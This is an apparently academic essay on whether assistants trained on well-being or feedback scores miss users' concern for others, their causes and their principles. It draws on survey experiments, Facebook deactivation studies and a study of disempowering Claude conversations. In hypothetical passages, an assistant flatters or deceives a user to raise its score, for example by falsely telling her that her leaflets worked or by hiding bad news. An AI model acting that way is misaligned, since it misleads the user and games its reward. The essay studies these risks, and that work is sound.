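A company that tunes its assistant to well-being scores could reply that it doesn't need to measure Ana's progress on the landfill, because helping other people makes the helper happier. An assistant that learns to raise Ana's happiness would then also learn to support what she does for her father and her town. This is the best defence of well-being targets, because the company accepts that people care about others and claims that the score already reflects it.

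An assistant recommends one option over another, so the defence works only if helping scores higher than the alternative on the particular occasions when Ana has reason to help. A link between helping and happiness on average is not enough to show this.

### Spending money on other people

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment published in 2008 by the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton. They gave people a small sum of money in the morning and told them to spend it that day, either on themselves or on someone else. By the evening, those who had spent it on someone else reported being happier. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the result can't be explained by happy people being more generous.

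That experiment was small. In 2020 the same three researchers and two colleagues reported larger replications, with predictions registered in advance. Students who bought something for a stranger in need were happier afterwards than those who bought something for themselves. When people only remembered a past purchase, one experiment found no benefit from having spent on others, and a larger one found a small benefit.

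Suppose that helping raises happiness by 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If happiness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen helper will be happier than a randomly chosen non-helper about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if helping had no effect. A company with millions of users could easily detect that difference, but it could infer very little from one user's score about whether she had helped anyone.

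The participants in 2008 were also spending money the researchers had just given them, on an errand that took part of a day. The result makes it plausible that Ana enjoys bringing a neighbour soup, but it is much weaker evidence that she enjoys getting up four times a night for her father.

### Choosing the option that would make you less happy

A more direct test is to ask people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people compared a job paying $80,000 with time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with time for 6 hours.

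In 83 per cent of cases, on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. This supports the defence of happiness scores, though most of the scenarios were about a person's own sleep, money or career.

Three of the scenarios were more like Ana's choices. Benjamin and colleagues asked students to imagine that they had promised to go to a close friend's birthday dinner and then won front-row seats for their favourite musician's last night in town. They asked patients to imagine being the only witness when a truck hit a parked car and drove off. Reporting it meant waiting for the police and perhaps missing a concert. In the third scenario, students had to decide whether to spend $500 and ten hours flying to the first special family gathering in three years.

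| What people could do for others | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Did it, expecting to be less happy | Didn't do it, expecting to be less happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a promise to go to a friend's dinner | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Report the truck | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Go to the family gathering | 83% | 5% | 12% |

The percentages for the dinner and the gathering leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

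The promised dinner was the only scenario in which more people gave up happiness for someone else than the reverse. In the truck scenario, 77 per cent of the patients thought reporting it would make them happier, but only 72 per cent said they would report it. If an assistant had advised each of them to do whatever they expected to make them happier, more of them would have done their duty.

Most of the other mismatches involved money. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected to be happier with it. Among the students, 23 per cent would take the job with less sleep and higher pay although they expected to be happier in the other one, and 1 per cent would take the lower-paid job although they expected to be happier in the higher-paid one. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show commitment in Sen's sense, because someone who takes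 the better-paid job may want the money for her father's care or for a bigger car.

The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, then estimated how much each aspect affected choices when the rest, including the student's own happiness, stayed the same. One extra point of expected happiness on a seven-point scale moved the choice by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. A point of purpose moved it by 0.12, a point of family happiness by 0.08, and a point of social status by 0.06.

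Suppose one option would lower Ana's own happiness by 1 point, but raise her family's happiness by 3 points and her sense of purpose by 2. If she weighed these things like the average student, the sum would be

−0.46 + 3 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.12 = +0.02

and she would be almost indifferent. The students did care about their families beyond the effect on their own happiness, but it took a large benefit to the family to make up for a small loss to themselves.

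The 83 per cent is also an average, and the rate varied widely between decisions. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, 95 per cent chose that option when deciding between a free apple and a free orange, but only 62 per cent did when deciding between an interesting internship and a dull one that would help their careers. Benjamin and colleagues found that expected happiness predicted choices least well in scenarios modelled on decisions that students considered important. An assistant that followed predicted happiness could therefore be right about most of a person's choices but wrong about many of those that matter most to her.

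### Mistakes about one's own feelings

Defenders of happiness scores can answer that people are often wrong about what will make them happy. Dunn and her colleagues asked another group of students to guess the result of their spending experiment, and most wrongly expected people to be happier after spending the money on themselves. If people underestimate how much they will enjoy helping, some acts that look like sacrifices don't lower their happiness.

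But wrong predictions can't explain the mismatches in the scenario study, because it compared people's choices with their own predictions. Suppose a student expects her happiness to be 8 out of 10 at the concert and 6 at the dinner, and chooses the dinner. Even if the dinner turns out to be a 9, she chose it believing it would make her less happy than the concert, so the happiness she expected can't be her reason.

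Her choice to keep the promise is probably commitment under Sen's 1977 definition, which depends on motive. It isn't under his later definition, which depends on effects, because the dinner left her better off. If most people who keep such promises enjoy themselves more than they expected, keeping them will score higher on happiness than their predictions suggest.

To separate these cases, a study would need people's predictions, their real choices, and measurements of how they felt afterwards. It would also have to randomly assign some people to each option, since nobody can attend both the dinner and the concert. The scenario study recorded predictions and imagined choices, but not later feelings. The 2008 spending experiment measured later feelings, but the researchers chose whom the money was spent on. So the experiment can show that spending on others makes people happier, but not that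 people choose to do it for a reason other than their own happiness.

People could also make a different kind of mistake when they choose. Hsee and colleagues, whose work Benjamin and colleagues discuss, argue that people give too little weight to how they expect to feel and too much to things that seem rational, such as the size of a salary. This fits the choices between jobs better than the choice about the promised dinner. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about choosing an option that would make them less happy, only 7 per cent called this a mistake, and 23 per cent thought they would regret it. Many students explained such choices by the happiness of their family and friends, or by long-term goals such as a career.

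The researchers also asked many participants what they would want themselves to choose, in case their choices only showed weak self-control. In 28 per cent of cases, their answer differed from what they said they would choose. Leaving these cases out didn't change the main finding that people cared about things besides their own happiness.

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* raises a separate problem with treating generous choices as proof of what someone wants. In its example, Norma divides some money equally because she feels responsible for the outcome, although she would prefer somebody else to give her all of it. The paper concludes that a planner guided by her choices would wrongly think equal shares were best for her. That seems right if the planner cares only about how well off Norma is. But if it also matters to Norma that she treats people fairly, deciding for her and giving her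 all the money would prevent her from doing something she values.

### How family, morality and strangers rank

The scenarios covered only a few choices. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012; final version 2014) tested many more of the things people might want. The study had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might, for example, offer somewhat better health but slightly worse family relationships than the other. The study used these choices to estimate a weight for each of 113 aspects of life. A weight of 0.46 means that changing an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other moves the average choice by 46 per cent of the scale.

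| Aspect | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Your family's happiness | 0.43 | 2 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Satisfaction with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Sense of making a difference and contributing to others' well-being | 0.29 | 18 |
| Feeling that what you do is worthwhile | 0.28 | 20 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 39 |
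| Your friends' happiness | 0.19 | between 74 and 75 |

People gave more weight to living by their values than to feeling happy, so a score based only on feelings would leave out much of what they say they want. But the item with the most weight combines a person's own well-being with her family's, and the item about contributing to others refers to her sense of contributing. Neither item shows how much people would give up to benefit someone else if that benefit didn't affect them.

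Participants also voted on imaginary policies that would affect the whole country. In these votes, a society that helps the poor and others who struggle had a weight of 0.30, about the same as people's health. Contributing to others' well-being rose from 18th place to 4th. The landfill is a policy question too, and Ana's choices about her own life may not show how much she cares about it.

People appear less altruistic in a later survey, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). It asked people to rate 126 aspects of their current lives from 0 to 100, then to choose between small improvements or small declines in those ratings. One point of children's health was worth 67 times as much as one point of the average aspect. Family well-being, financial stability and other aspects of health generally ranked high, but benefits to other people and to the world at large were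 in the bottom tenth, along with status. One version of the paper reports 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, while another reports 896 respondents and over half a million choices.

The two studies used different wording and scales, and people may place less value on improving something they already have plenty of. Still, family ranked near the top in both, and both suggest that people care much less about strangers when thinking about their own lives. The defence of happiness scores is therefore more convincing for Ana's care of her father than for her campaign.

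Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked people in the UK and the US to trade happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. An earlier version of the paper reports a sample of nearly 13,000. On average, people preferred happiness to everything on the list except health, and they preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives. This supports happiness as a target more strongly than Benjamin's surveys do. But every option was part of the respondent's own life, so the study doesn't test whether people would give up happiness to keep a promise or help a stranger.

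People's answers also depend on the lives they already have. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 4,000 people, found that happier people more often chose happy lives and healthier people more often chose healthy ones. Average weights could be wrong for Ana, who is tired and rarely gets an evening off. They could be even less accurate outside Britain and America. According to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, almost everyone would rather be happy than unhappy, but ideal levels of happiness tend to be highest in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

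### Whom a happiness answer includes

People may give a lot of weight to other people's lives when they choose, but a happiness score might already include some of that weight. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people about their well-being and then asked whom they had been thinking of when they answered. People said they had given the most weight to themselves, the next most to their immediate family, and less or none to wider circles.

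The researchers describe this with a model in which a person's choices and her survey answers can give other people different weights. A simplified version for Ana and her father is

value in her choices = her own benefit + a × her father's benefit

value in her answer = her own benefit + b × her father's benefit

Suppose getting up at night makes Ana worse off by 2 points and her father better off by 3. If she gives his benefit full weight when she chooses (a = 1), getting up is worth −2 + 3 = +1. If she gives it half weight when she answers the survey (b = 0.5), getting up is worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. She would choose to get up, but a company that maximized her survey answers would advise her to stay in bed, even though those answers partly count her father's benefit.

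Changing the question can bring b closer to a. When the researchers asked about "family" well-being instead of "personal" well-being, people gave their families much more weight. A company could do the same, although Ana would still be reporting what she believes about her father. The landfill would be harder to include, because most of the people it would affect are outside her family.

Research on family carers shows why the choice of question matters. In 2003 Martin Pinquart and Silvia Sörensen combined many earlier studies and found that carers were more stressed and depressed than people who weren't caring for anyone. The difference was larger among people caring for someone with dementia. Caring may not have caused all of the distress, since a daughter would also be sad about her father's illness if her brother looked after him.

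A company could ask about more than mood. Since 2011, the UK's statistics office has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and how worthwhile the things they do are. After a bad night, Ana might answer 3 out of 10 on the happiness question and 9 on the worthwhile question. A company would count her care as a loss if it used only the first question, but could count it as a gain if it used only the second.

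Combining the questions into one score doesn't settle the matter. In the table above, feeling happy has a weight of 0.26 and feeling that what one does is worthwhile has a weight of 0.28. If caring for her father lowered Ana's happiness as much as it raised her sense that what she does is worthwhile, her combined score would hardly change. If it also raised her anxiety by the same amount, the score would fall, because freedom from anxiety had a weight of 0.13 in the 2012 survey. The company would then be advising her to do less for her father because of the weights it had chosen for three questions about herself.

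### How large the gap is

The three scenarios about other people give the most direct estimate of how often happiness and commitment conflict. Most people saw no conflict, because they expected acting for others to make them happier: 56 per cent for the dinner, 77 per cent for reporting the truck and 80 per cent for the family gathering. Among those who expected to be less happy, 34, 30 and 25 per cent respectively said they would do it anyway.

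These shares depend on how much happiness is at stake. Some of the Denver patients chose several times between becoming an artist whose work would have an impact after their death and earning more money, with a different income each time. On average, 12 per cent chose the option they expected to make them less happy at any given income, but 22 per cent of those whose answers were consistent did so at one or more of the incomes. A single question therefore misses people who would give up a little happiness for something else, but less than that question would require.

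The survey method could also have made the gap look larger. In the scenarios that allowed the comparison, the share of people favouring an option differed between the happiness question and the choice question by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. Benjamin and colleagues think being asked both questions may have led some people to look for a difference and so give different answers.

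The choices in these studies were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as better than they are. In the 2012 survey of 113 aspects, social status and power over others had negative weights, although there is plenty of evidence that people care about status. In the students' scenarios, by contrast, status helped predict which career they would choose. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found that people gave more weight to aspects that sounded socially desirable, but social desirability explained only 15 per cent of the differences between weights.

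It isn't clear whether this bias widens or narrows the gap. Someone who says she would report the truck even though the concert would make her happier may actually drive on, so the survey would overstate how often people give up happiness for others. But someone else may say that reporting it would make her happier because that answer sounds better, when she would in fact report it reluctantly and resent missing the concert. The survey would then record no conflict between her choice and her happiness.

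## Causes: aims whose success lies outside the user's experience

In a survey today, Ana could say what would make her happier and what she would choose, but not yet whether her campaign has worked. Suppose she last talks to the assistant about the landfill in the week she files her objection, and the county takes another two years to decide. The company has her thumbs-up within a minute and her well-being questionnaire within two weeks. It scores the conversation and trains the assistant on that score before the county decides.

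The county may eventually refuse the landfill or approve it, but the first two weeks are the same either way. The company's records of those weeks are the same too, so the conversation gets the same score:

score = f(records up to week 2)

The company finished scoring the conversation in week 2, but the decision comes in week 104, so the score fails the invariance test for Ana's cause. Even if the result makes her overjoyed, her feelings come too late to affect the score.

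The company could survey her again after two years, but it would be even harder to tell which conversation had helped, because there would be about 2,000 of them instead of forty. Waiting doesn't help if she never hears the result, as with Parfit's stranger on the train, or can't tell what part she played in it. If eleven residents object on groundwater grounds and the county refuses, Ana may never know whether ten objections would have been enough.

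To give credit in advance for making a refusal more likely, the company would need records of many planning decisions and the objections that came before them. Clicks, ratings and well-being questionnaires don't contain this information.

### Feeling helpful and being helpful

Ana can say much sooner whether she feels she has helped. Economists call the satisfaction people get from the act of giving "warm glow", and the economist James Andreoni distinguished it from caring about what the gift achieves. In their notation, two extreme kinds of donor have these utility functions:

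pure altruist: u(c, Y)

pure warm-glow giver: u(c, g)

Here c is the donor's own consumption, Y is the good that everyone's gifts produce together, and g is her own gift. If a stranger pays for a village well before the donor can, Y is the same, so an altruist loses nothing, but a warm-glow giver misses the chance to give. Most donors are probably somewhere between the two.

In *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, Null (2011) tested how much donors respond to what their gifts achieve. According to the working paper of the same title, the participants were 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. They divided $100 between their own club and three development charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. At each session, Null carried out one randomly chosen decision with real money.

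At first, each charity would receive an extra dollar for every dollar donated, and 70 per cent of participants gave to all three. Null then changed the match to 50 cents for one charity, $1 for another and $1.50 for the third. Someone who had thought the charities equally good, and cared only about how much help the money would buy, would now give everything to the charity with the $1.50 match. Only 14 people, or 7 per cent, moved their whole gift to whichever of their chosen charities had the highest match. Another 62 moved part of their gift towards a higher match, 44 changed nothing, and 23 moved money towards a lower match. Overall, participants gave up matching money worth a quarter of their gifts.

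Null also offered to tell donors which of the three charities would get a match of $3 per dollar, while the other two got $1.50, if they gave up $5 of their gift. Suppose a donor has $60 to give. If she splits it equally without knowing the rates, the charities receive $180 including the matching money. If she pays for the information and gives the remaining $55 to the best-matched charity, it receives $220. Of the 140 people who could increase the total their charities received by paying, 58 did.

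These results don't prove that the other donors cared only about warm glow. Someone who cares deeply about results may still spread her money in case one charity wastes it. Some participants may also have misunderstood the offer of information, since 40 per cent of those who could have profited from buying similar information about their own investment didn't buy it either. In the published version, Null treats both warm glow and caution about risk as important, and is less sure what the refusals to buy information mean.

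Null describes an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman (2008) whose result is harder to explain by caution. Whenever a participant gave money to a charity, the researchers reduced their own contribution by the same amount, so the charity's total did not change. More than half of the participants gave anyway.

Suppose a company trained its assistant to make users feel helpful. To see what this would reward, suppose also that the glow from each gift grows with its square root, so that a first small gift to a charity feels better than adding the same amount to a large one. Ana has the same $60 to give:

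three gifts of $20: 3 × √20 ≈ 13.4

one gift of $55: √55 ≈ 7.4

The assistant would score higher by advising her to split the money, although the charities would receive $40 less in total.

Lilley and Slonim (2014) found a similar preference in *The price of warm glow*, which explains why people volunteer their time even when a donation would do more for the charity. Ana might enjoy a Saturday of leafleting with friends much more than working an extra shift to help pay for a hydrologist's report. An assistant trained on her feelings would recommend leafleting, even if the report would do more to stop the landfill.

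People take results into account, as far as they know them. Wu, Owen and Videras (2011), in *More Information Is Not Always Better*, surveyed people about what they do for the environment and found that they more often did things they believed would have a large effect, whether or not they were right. If the target were how helpful Ana feels, results would therefore affect the assistant's score only through her beliefs, and the assistant could raise its score by telling her, truly or not, that her leaflets had persuaded two county commissioners.

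*(Un)Informed Charitable Giving* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2011) shows in a theoretical model that warm glow, the pleasure of giving, doesn't necessarily weaken a donor's incentive to become informed. Ana may want to find out whether her leaflets work so that she can enjoy handing them out. But if they don't work, learning this will spoil her Saturday, so training on her feelings would favour an assistant that didn't mention it.

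### Happier and less informed without Facebook

People can feel better while losing something else they may care about. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and they reported higher well-being. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

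*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. After the election, they asked all participants how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index.

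People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on the index than people who left for one. If feelings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the six-week group would feel better than one from the one-week group about 52 per cent of the time. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Psychological interventions improve emotional state by 0.27 on average, according to a review they cite.

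*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results separately. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online, but had almost no effect on whether people voted. Leaving Facebook did not significantly change the study's overall measure of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested people knew less general news, though they may also have believed less misinformation.

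*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election. The researchers tested knowledge by asking which of twelve headlines were true. Compared with the control group, people assigned only to deactivate were slightly happier and slightly worse at recognizing true political news, but no more likely to believe false news. The researchers combined these results with those of earlier experiments and estimated that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers political knowledge by 0.09.

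If Ana asked an assistant trained on a mood score whether she should leave Facebook, these averages would support answering yes. Leaving may well improve her mood. But the mood score would have been the same if leaving Facebook had improved people's moods by the same amount without reducing their political knowledge, so it can't show whether the gain is worth the loss to someone who wants to be informed.

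This doesn't mean that such a person should stay on Facebook. The loss of 0.09 and the gain of 0.05 can't be compared directly, because the first measures how well people recognize headlines and the second how they feel, and someone has to decide how much each matters. Ana might also leave Facebook and subscribe to the county newspaper, though this would take some effort. The French participants who left Facebook reported spending less time on political news overall, even when the researchers sent them messages that included advice on checking information. These experiments also covered only people who were willing to leave for the money, and only a few weeks around an election.

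In the 2018 experiment, people kept using Facebook less after their four weeks away and valued it less. Many of them seem to have preferred less Facebook after trying both, which defenders of well-being scores can cite in their favor. But the participants knew more about how they had felt than about the news they had missed. If Ana leaves Facebook and never sees the notice of the planning hearing, she can't regret missing the hearing until she learns about it.

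A company that wanted to include political knowledge could at least test Ana on headlines. The test could show that she knows about the hearing, but not whether attending it will help stop the landfill.

### Asking whether a post is good for the world

Companies can also ask users about something other than the users themselves. In 2020 Facebook asked people whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, according to the New York Times report *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and showed those posts lower in the feed.

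In early tests, the model made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", Facebook's word for visits. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

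The strength of the demotion matters because predicted engagement still counts. Take the earlier example in which the video of neighbours shouting scored 1.05 and the hearing notice 0.40. Suppose the model gives the video a 60 per cent chance of being called bad for the world and the notice a 5 per cent chance, and the company subtracts that probability times a penalty:

penalty of 2: video 1.05 − 1.20 = −0.15, notice 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

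penalty of 0.5: video 1.05 − 0.30 = 0.75, notice 0.40 − 0.025 = 0.375

With the larger penalty, Ana sees the notice first. With the smaller one, she sees the video first.

A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the internal summary gives the fall in visits as the reason for trying a different approach. Lindsay argued in *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media* that training algorithms on such surveys was very promising if Facebook would accept a short-term loss.

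The trial supports at least part of Lindsay's case. Facebook asked people to judge posts by their effect on the world, and a model could use their answers to change what other people saw. In this respect, the survey comes closer to Ana's cause than a well-being questionnaire does.

But people can be wrong about what is good for the world. After the 2020 election, false and misleading claims about discarded ballots spread widely on Facebook. Someone who believed them could sincerely have rated a post repeating them as good for the world because it seemed to expose fraud. For a few weeks, Facebook gave more weight to its own scores of publishers' journalistic quality, which did not depend on whether users believed a story. Mainstream news became more prominent, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

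A model trained on answers from everyone in Ana's town could predict how many of them would say a post about the landfill's threat to groundwater was good for the world, but it could not predict whether the landfill would contaminate the water.

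## Principles: limits on how a result may be reached

Ana's refusal to lie to her father concerns her own actions, unlike her campaign against the landfill. She may also wish that people told fewer lies, but that wish would be a cause, and a person can have either without the other.

### One lie that prevents two

On the evening of the planning hearing, a neighbour sits with Ana's father. Ten minutes before she must leave, Ana asks her assistant to write a note in her name for his bedside table, in case he wakes and asks for his wife. The assistant writes: "Mum is at her sister's tonight. She'll be home tomorrow." The note is a lie, but it would probably settle him. Without it, the neighbour, who sees nothing wrong with a comforting lie, will probably tell him two lies.

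Suppose the company had tried to build honesty into its score by counting lies:

score = −(number of lies anyone tells him)

with the note: −1

without the note: −2

The score is higher with the note, but Ana's principle that she will not lie to him forbids it, however many lies the neighbour tells. The score also fails the invariance test, because an evening with one lie gets the same score whether the lie comes from Ana or the neighbour.

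Counting only Ana's own lies comes closer to her principle, but it can still make lying the better choice. Suppose one lie tonight would calm her father for a week, and without it she would get so worn down that she told him two. Lying tonight gives the lower count, but her principle applies on each occasion, so she can't lie now to reduce her lies later.

Philosophers call such a limit an agent-relative constraint. An agent-neutral reason gives everyone the same aim, such as reducing the total number of lies. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, so Ana's reason is about the lies that Ana tells. A constraint is an agent-relative reason not to do something, even if doing it would lead to fewer such acts overall. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called these limits "side constraints" because they restrict how a person may pursue her goals rather than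 being goals themselves.

Samuel Scheffler challenged such constraints in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) by asking why, if lying is so bad, we should forbid a lie that prevents two more. Thomas Nagel gave one answer in *The View from Nowhere* (1986): someone who deliberately does harm, even for a good end, has to aim at the harm and adjust her behaviour to make sure it happens. To write the note, Ana would have to want her father to believe something false and choose her words so that he did. She may foresee the neighbour's lies, but she isn't aiming at them. This explains why the two cases feel so different to Ana, but it's less clear that it justifies the constraint, since her father is deceived either way.

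### George's job and Williams on integrity

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described a case in which nearly everything except a principle favors taking a job. George is an unemployed chemist with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George turns it down, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal.

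Taking the job would score better than refusing it on almost any metric. George's family would have more money and less strain, and even his cause would benefit, because the research would go more slowly. The only objection is that George himself would be making the weapons.

Williams argued that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, can't make sense of George's reluctance. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George must set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce more well-being, then other people's plans, including the zealous chemist's, determine what he does with his life. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and convictions.

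In Williams's other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to spare nineteen if a traveller named Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, so he was not defending absolute prohibitions. He objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious, as if it made no difference that Jim would be the killer.

If a company tried to add integrity to its score by asking Ana how true to herself she felt today, an assistant could raise her rating by persuading her that the note wasn't really a lie. Feeling true to herself also isn't why she refuses to lie.

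### Penalties and prohibitions

A reward model combines its learned penalty for lying with everything else in a reply's score. Suppose a lie lowers the score by 10 points, while comfort and sleep raise it. The assistant will avoid a lie that adds 9 points for comfort but tell one that adds 11. Raising the penalty to 100 makes lies rarer, but the assistant will still tell one that adds more than 100 points.

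An infinite penalty has the opposite problem. The assistant would score best by writing nothing, because almost any sentence has some chance of being false, and even a one-in-a-million chance makes the expected score minus infinity.

The company could instead forbid anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being false. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pointed out that two acts can each fall below such a limit while the pair exceeds it. If two independent sentences each have a 0.8 per cent chance of being false, a note containing both has about a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a falsehood, so the rule forbids the note even though it allows each sentence.

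A system can come closer to Nozick's view by discarding every reply that breaks the rule and then choosing the highest-scoring reply from the rest. This requires someone to state the rule and the system to recognize when a reply breaks it, but Ana stated no rule when she asked for the note.

### Messages that people regretted sending

If Ana leaves the note by the bed without reading it closely, she has done something she would never have chosen to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with an assistant could lead to this kind of result. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one example, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an assistant to write her public comment on a development plan,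 and the comment misstates her position.

This definition fits principles better than causes, because a person can see her situation accurately, judge for herself and act on her values, and still live in a world that doesn't match them. Ana is not disempowered in this sense if the landfill opens, but she is if she signs a false statement without realizing it.

Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. They used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values or what she did next, so the main ratings are of the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic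 gives these rates for severe cases:

| Form of potential | What the rating looks for | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms false or unfounded beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | About 1 in 6,000 |

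Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each form. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Ana's note would probably get a low rating for action distortion. She asked for only one note, and it was kind, whereas a severe rating requires a user to hand over many decisions. The rating model couldn't detect that the note broke her rule unless she had mentioned the rule.

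Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, and found signs of people acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then regretted it, often after a quarrel or a rejection. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotes. The real number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

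The automated ratings are only roughly accurate. When the researchers compared 350 ratings from 50 conversations with one person's labels, Opus 4.5 had chosen the same level 74 per cent of the time and come within one level 96 per cent of the time. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, so the rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. The screening step also removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full rating would have counted as having moderate or severe potential.

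### What users and preference models favoured

The researchers then rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to have received a thumbs-up.

The pattern changed where there were signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when people had acted against their own values, perhaps because they already regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users can therefore express regret with a thumbs-down, but only once they have noticed that something went wrong. Ana would probably give the note a thumbs-up as she hurried out.

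These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may simply want to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who asks for a finished message to her landlord may prefer to spend the evening on something else, in which case her thumbs-up is not a mistake.

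To find out whether training would encourage such replies, the researchers tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which users asked, for example, what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 classified which of them supported disempowerment. The preference model, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets.

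Suppose half the replies to a request take the decision out of the user's hands. A model that always avoided such replies would fail only when every reply in the set was of that kind:

best of 4 replies: (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

best of 8 replies: (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4 per cent

A model whose scores were unrelated to the difference would leave the rate at 50 per cent. The real preference model behaved much more like this one. Picking from larger sets did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. This is better than the thumbs data suggest, but it means training on such a model would not reliably remove these replies.

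The requests were not typical of real use, and the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy that judge might write Ana the same lie and add such a phrase.

### Principles in writing

Developers can answer that they write principles down and train models to follow them, rather than relying on metrics for them. Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec.

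The constitution's standard of honesty is very close to a constraint. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it is interacting with, even to say that it loves a gift it dislikes. The standard covers only Claude's own sincere assertions. When Claude drafts a note for Ana to sign, it isn't asserting anything itself, so whether it should help depends on the constitution's broader values and its guidance about harm. Claude could therefore help Ana break her own principle without violating this standard.

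OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that models should not pursue it on their own. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults, and a user can override even truthfulness with an explicit instruction.

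| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The user's final goals | Claude looks for the aim behind a request, and for unstated standards the reply should meet | The model follows the letter and spirit of instructions, within the chain of command |
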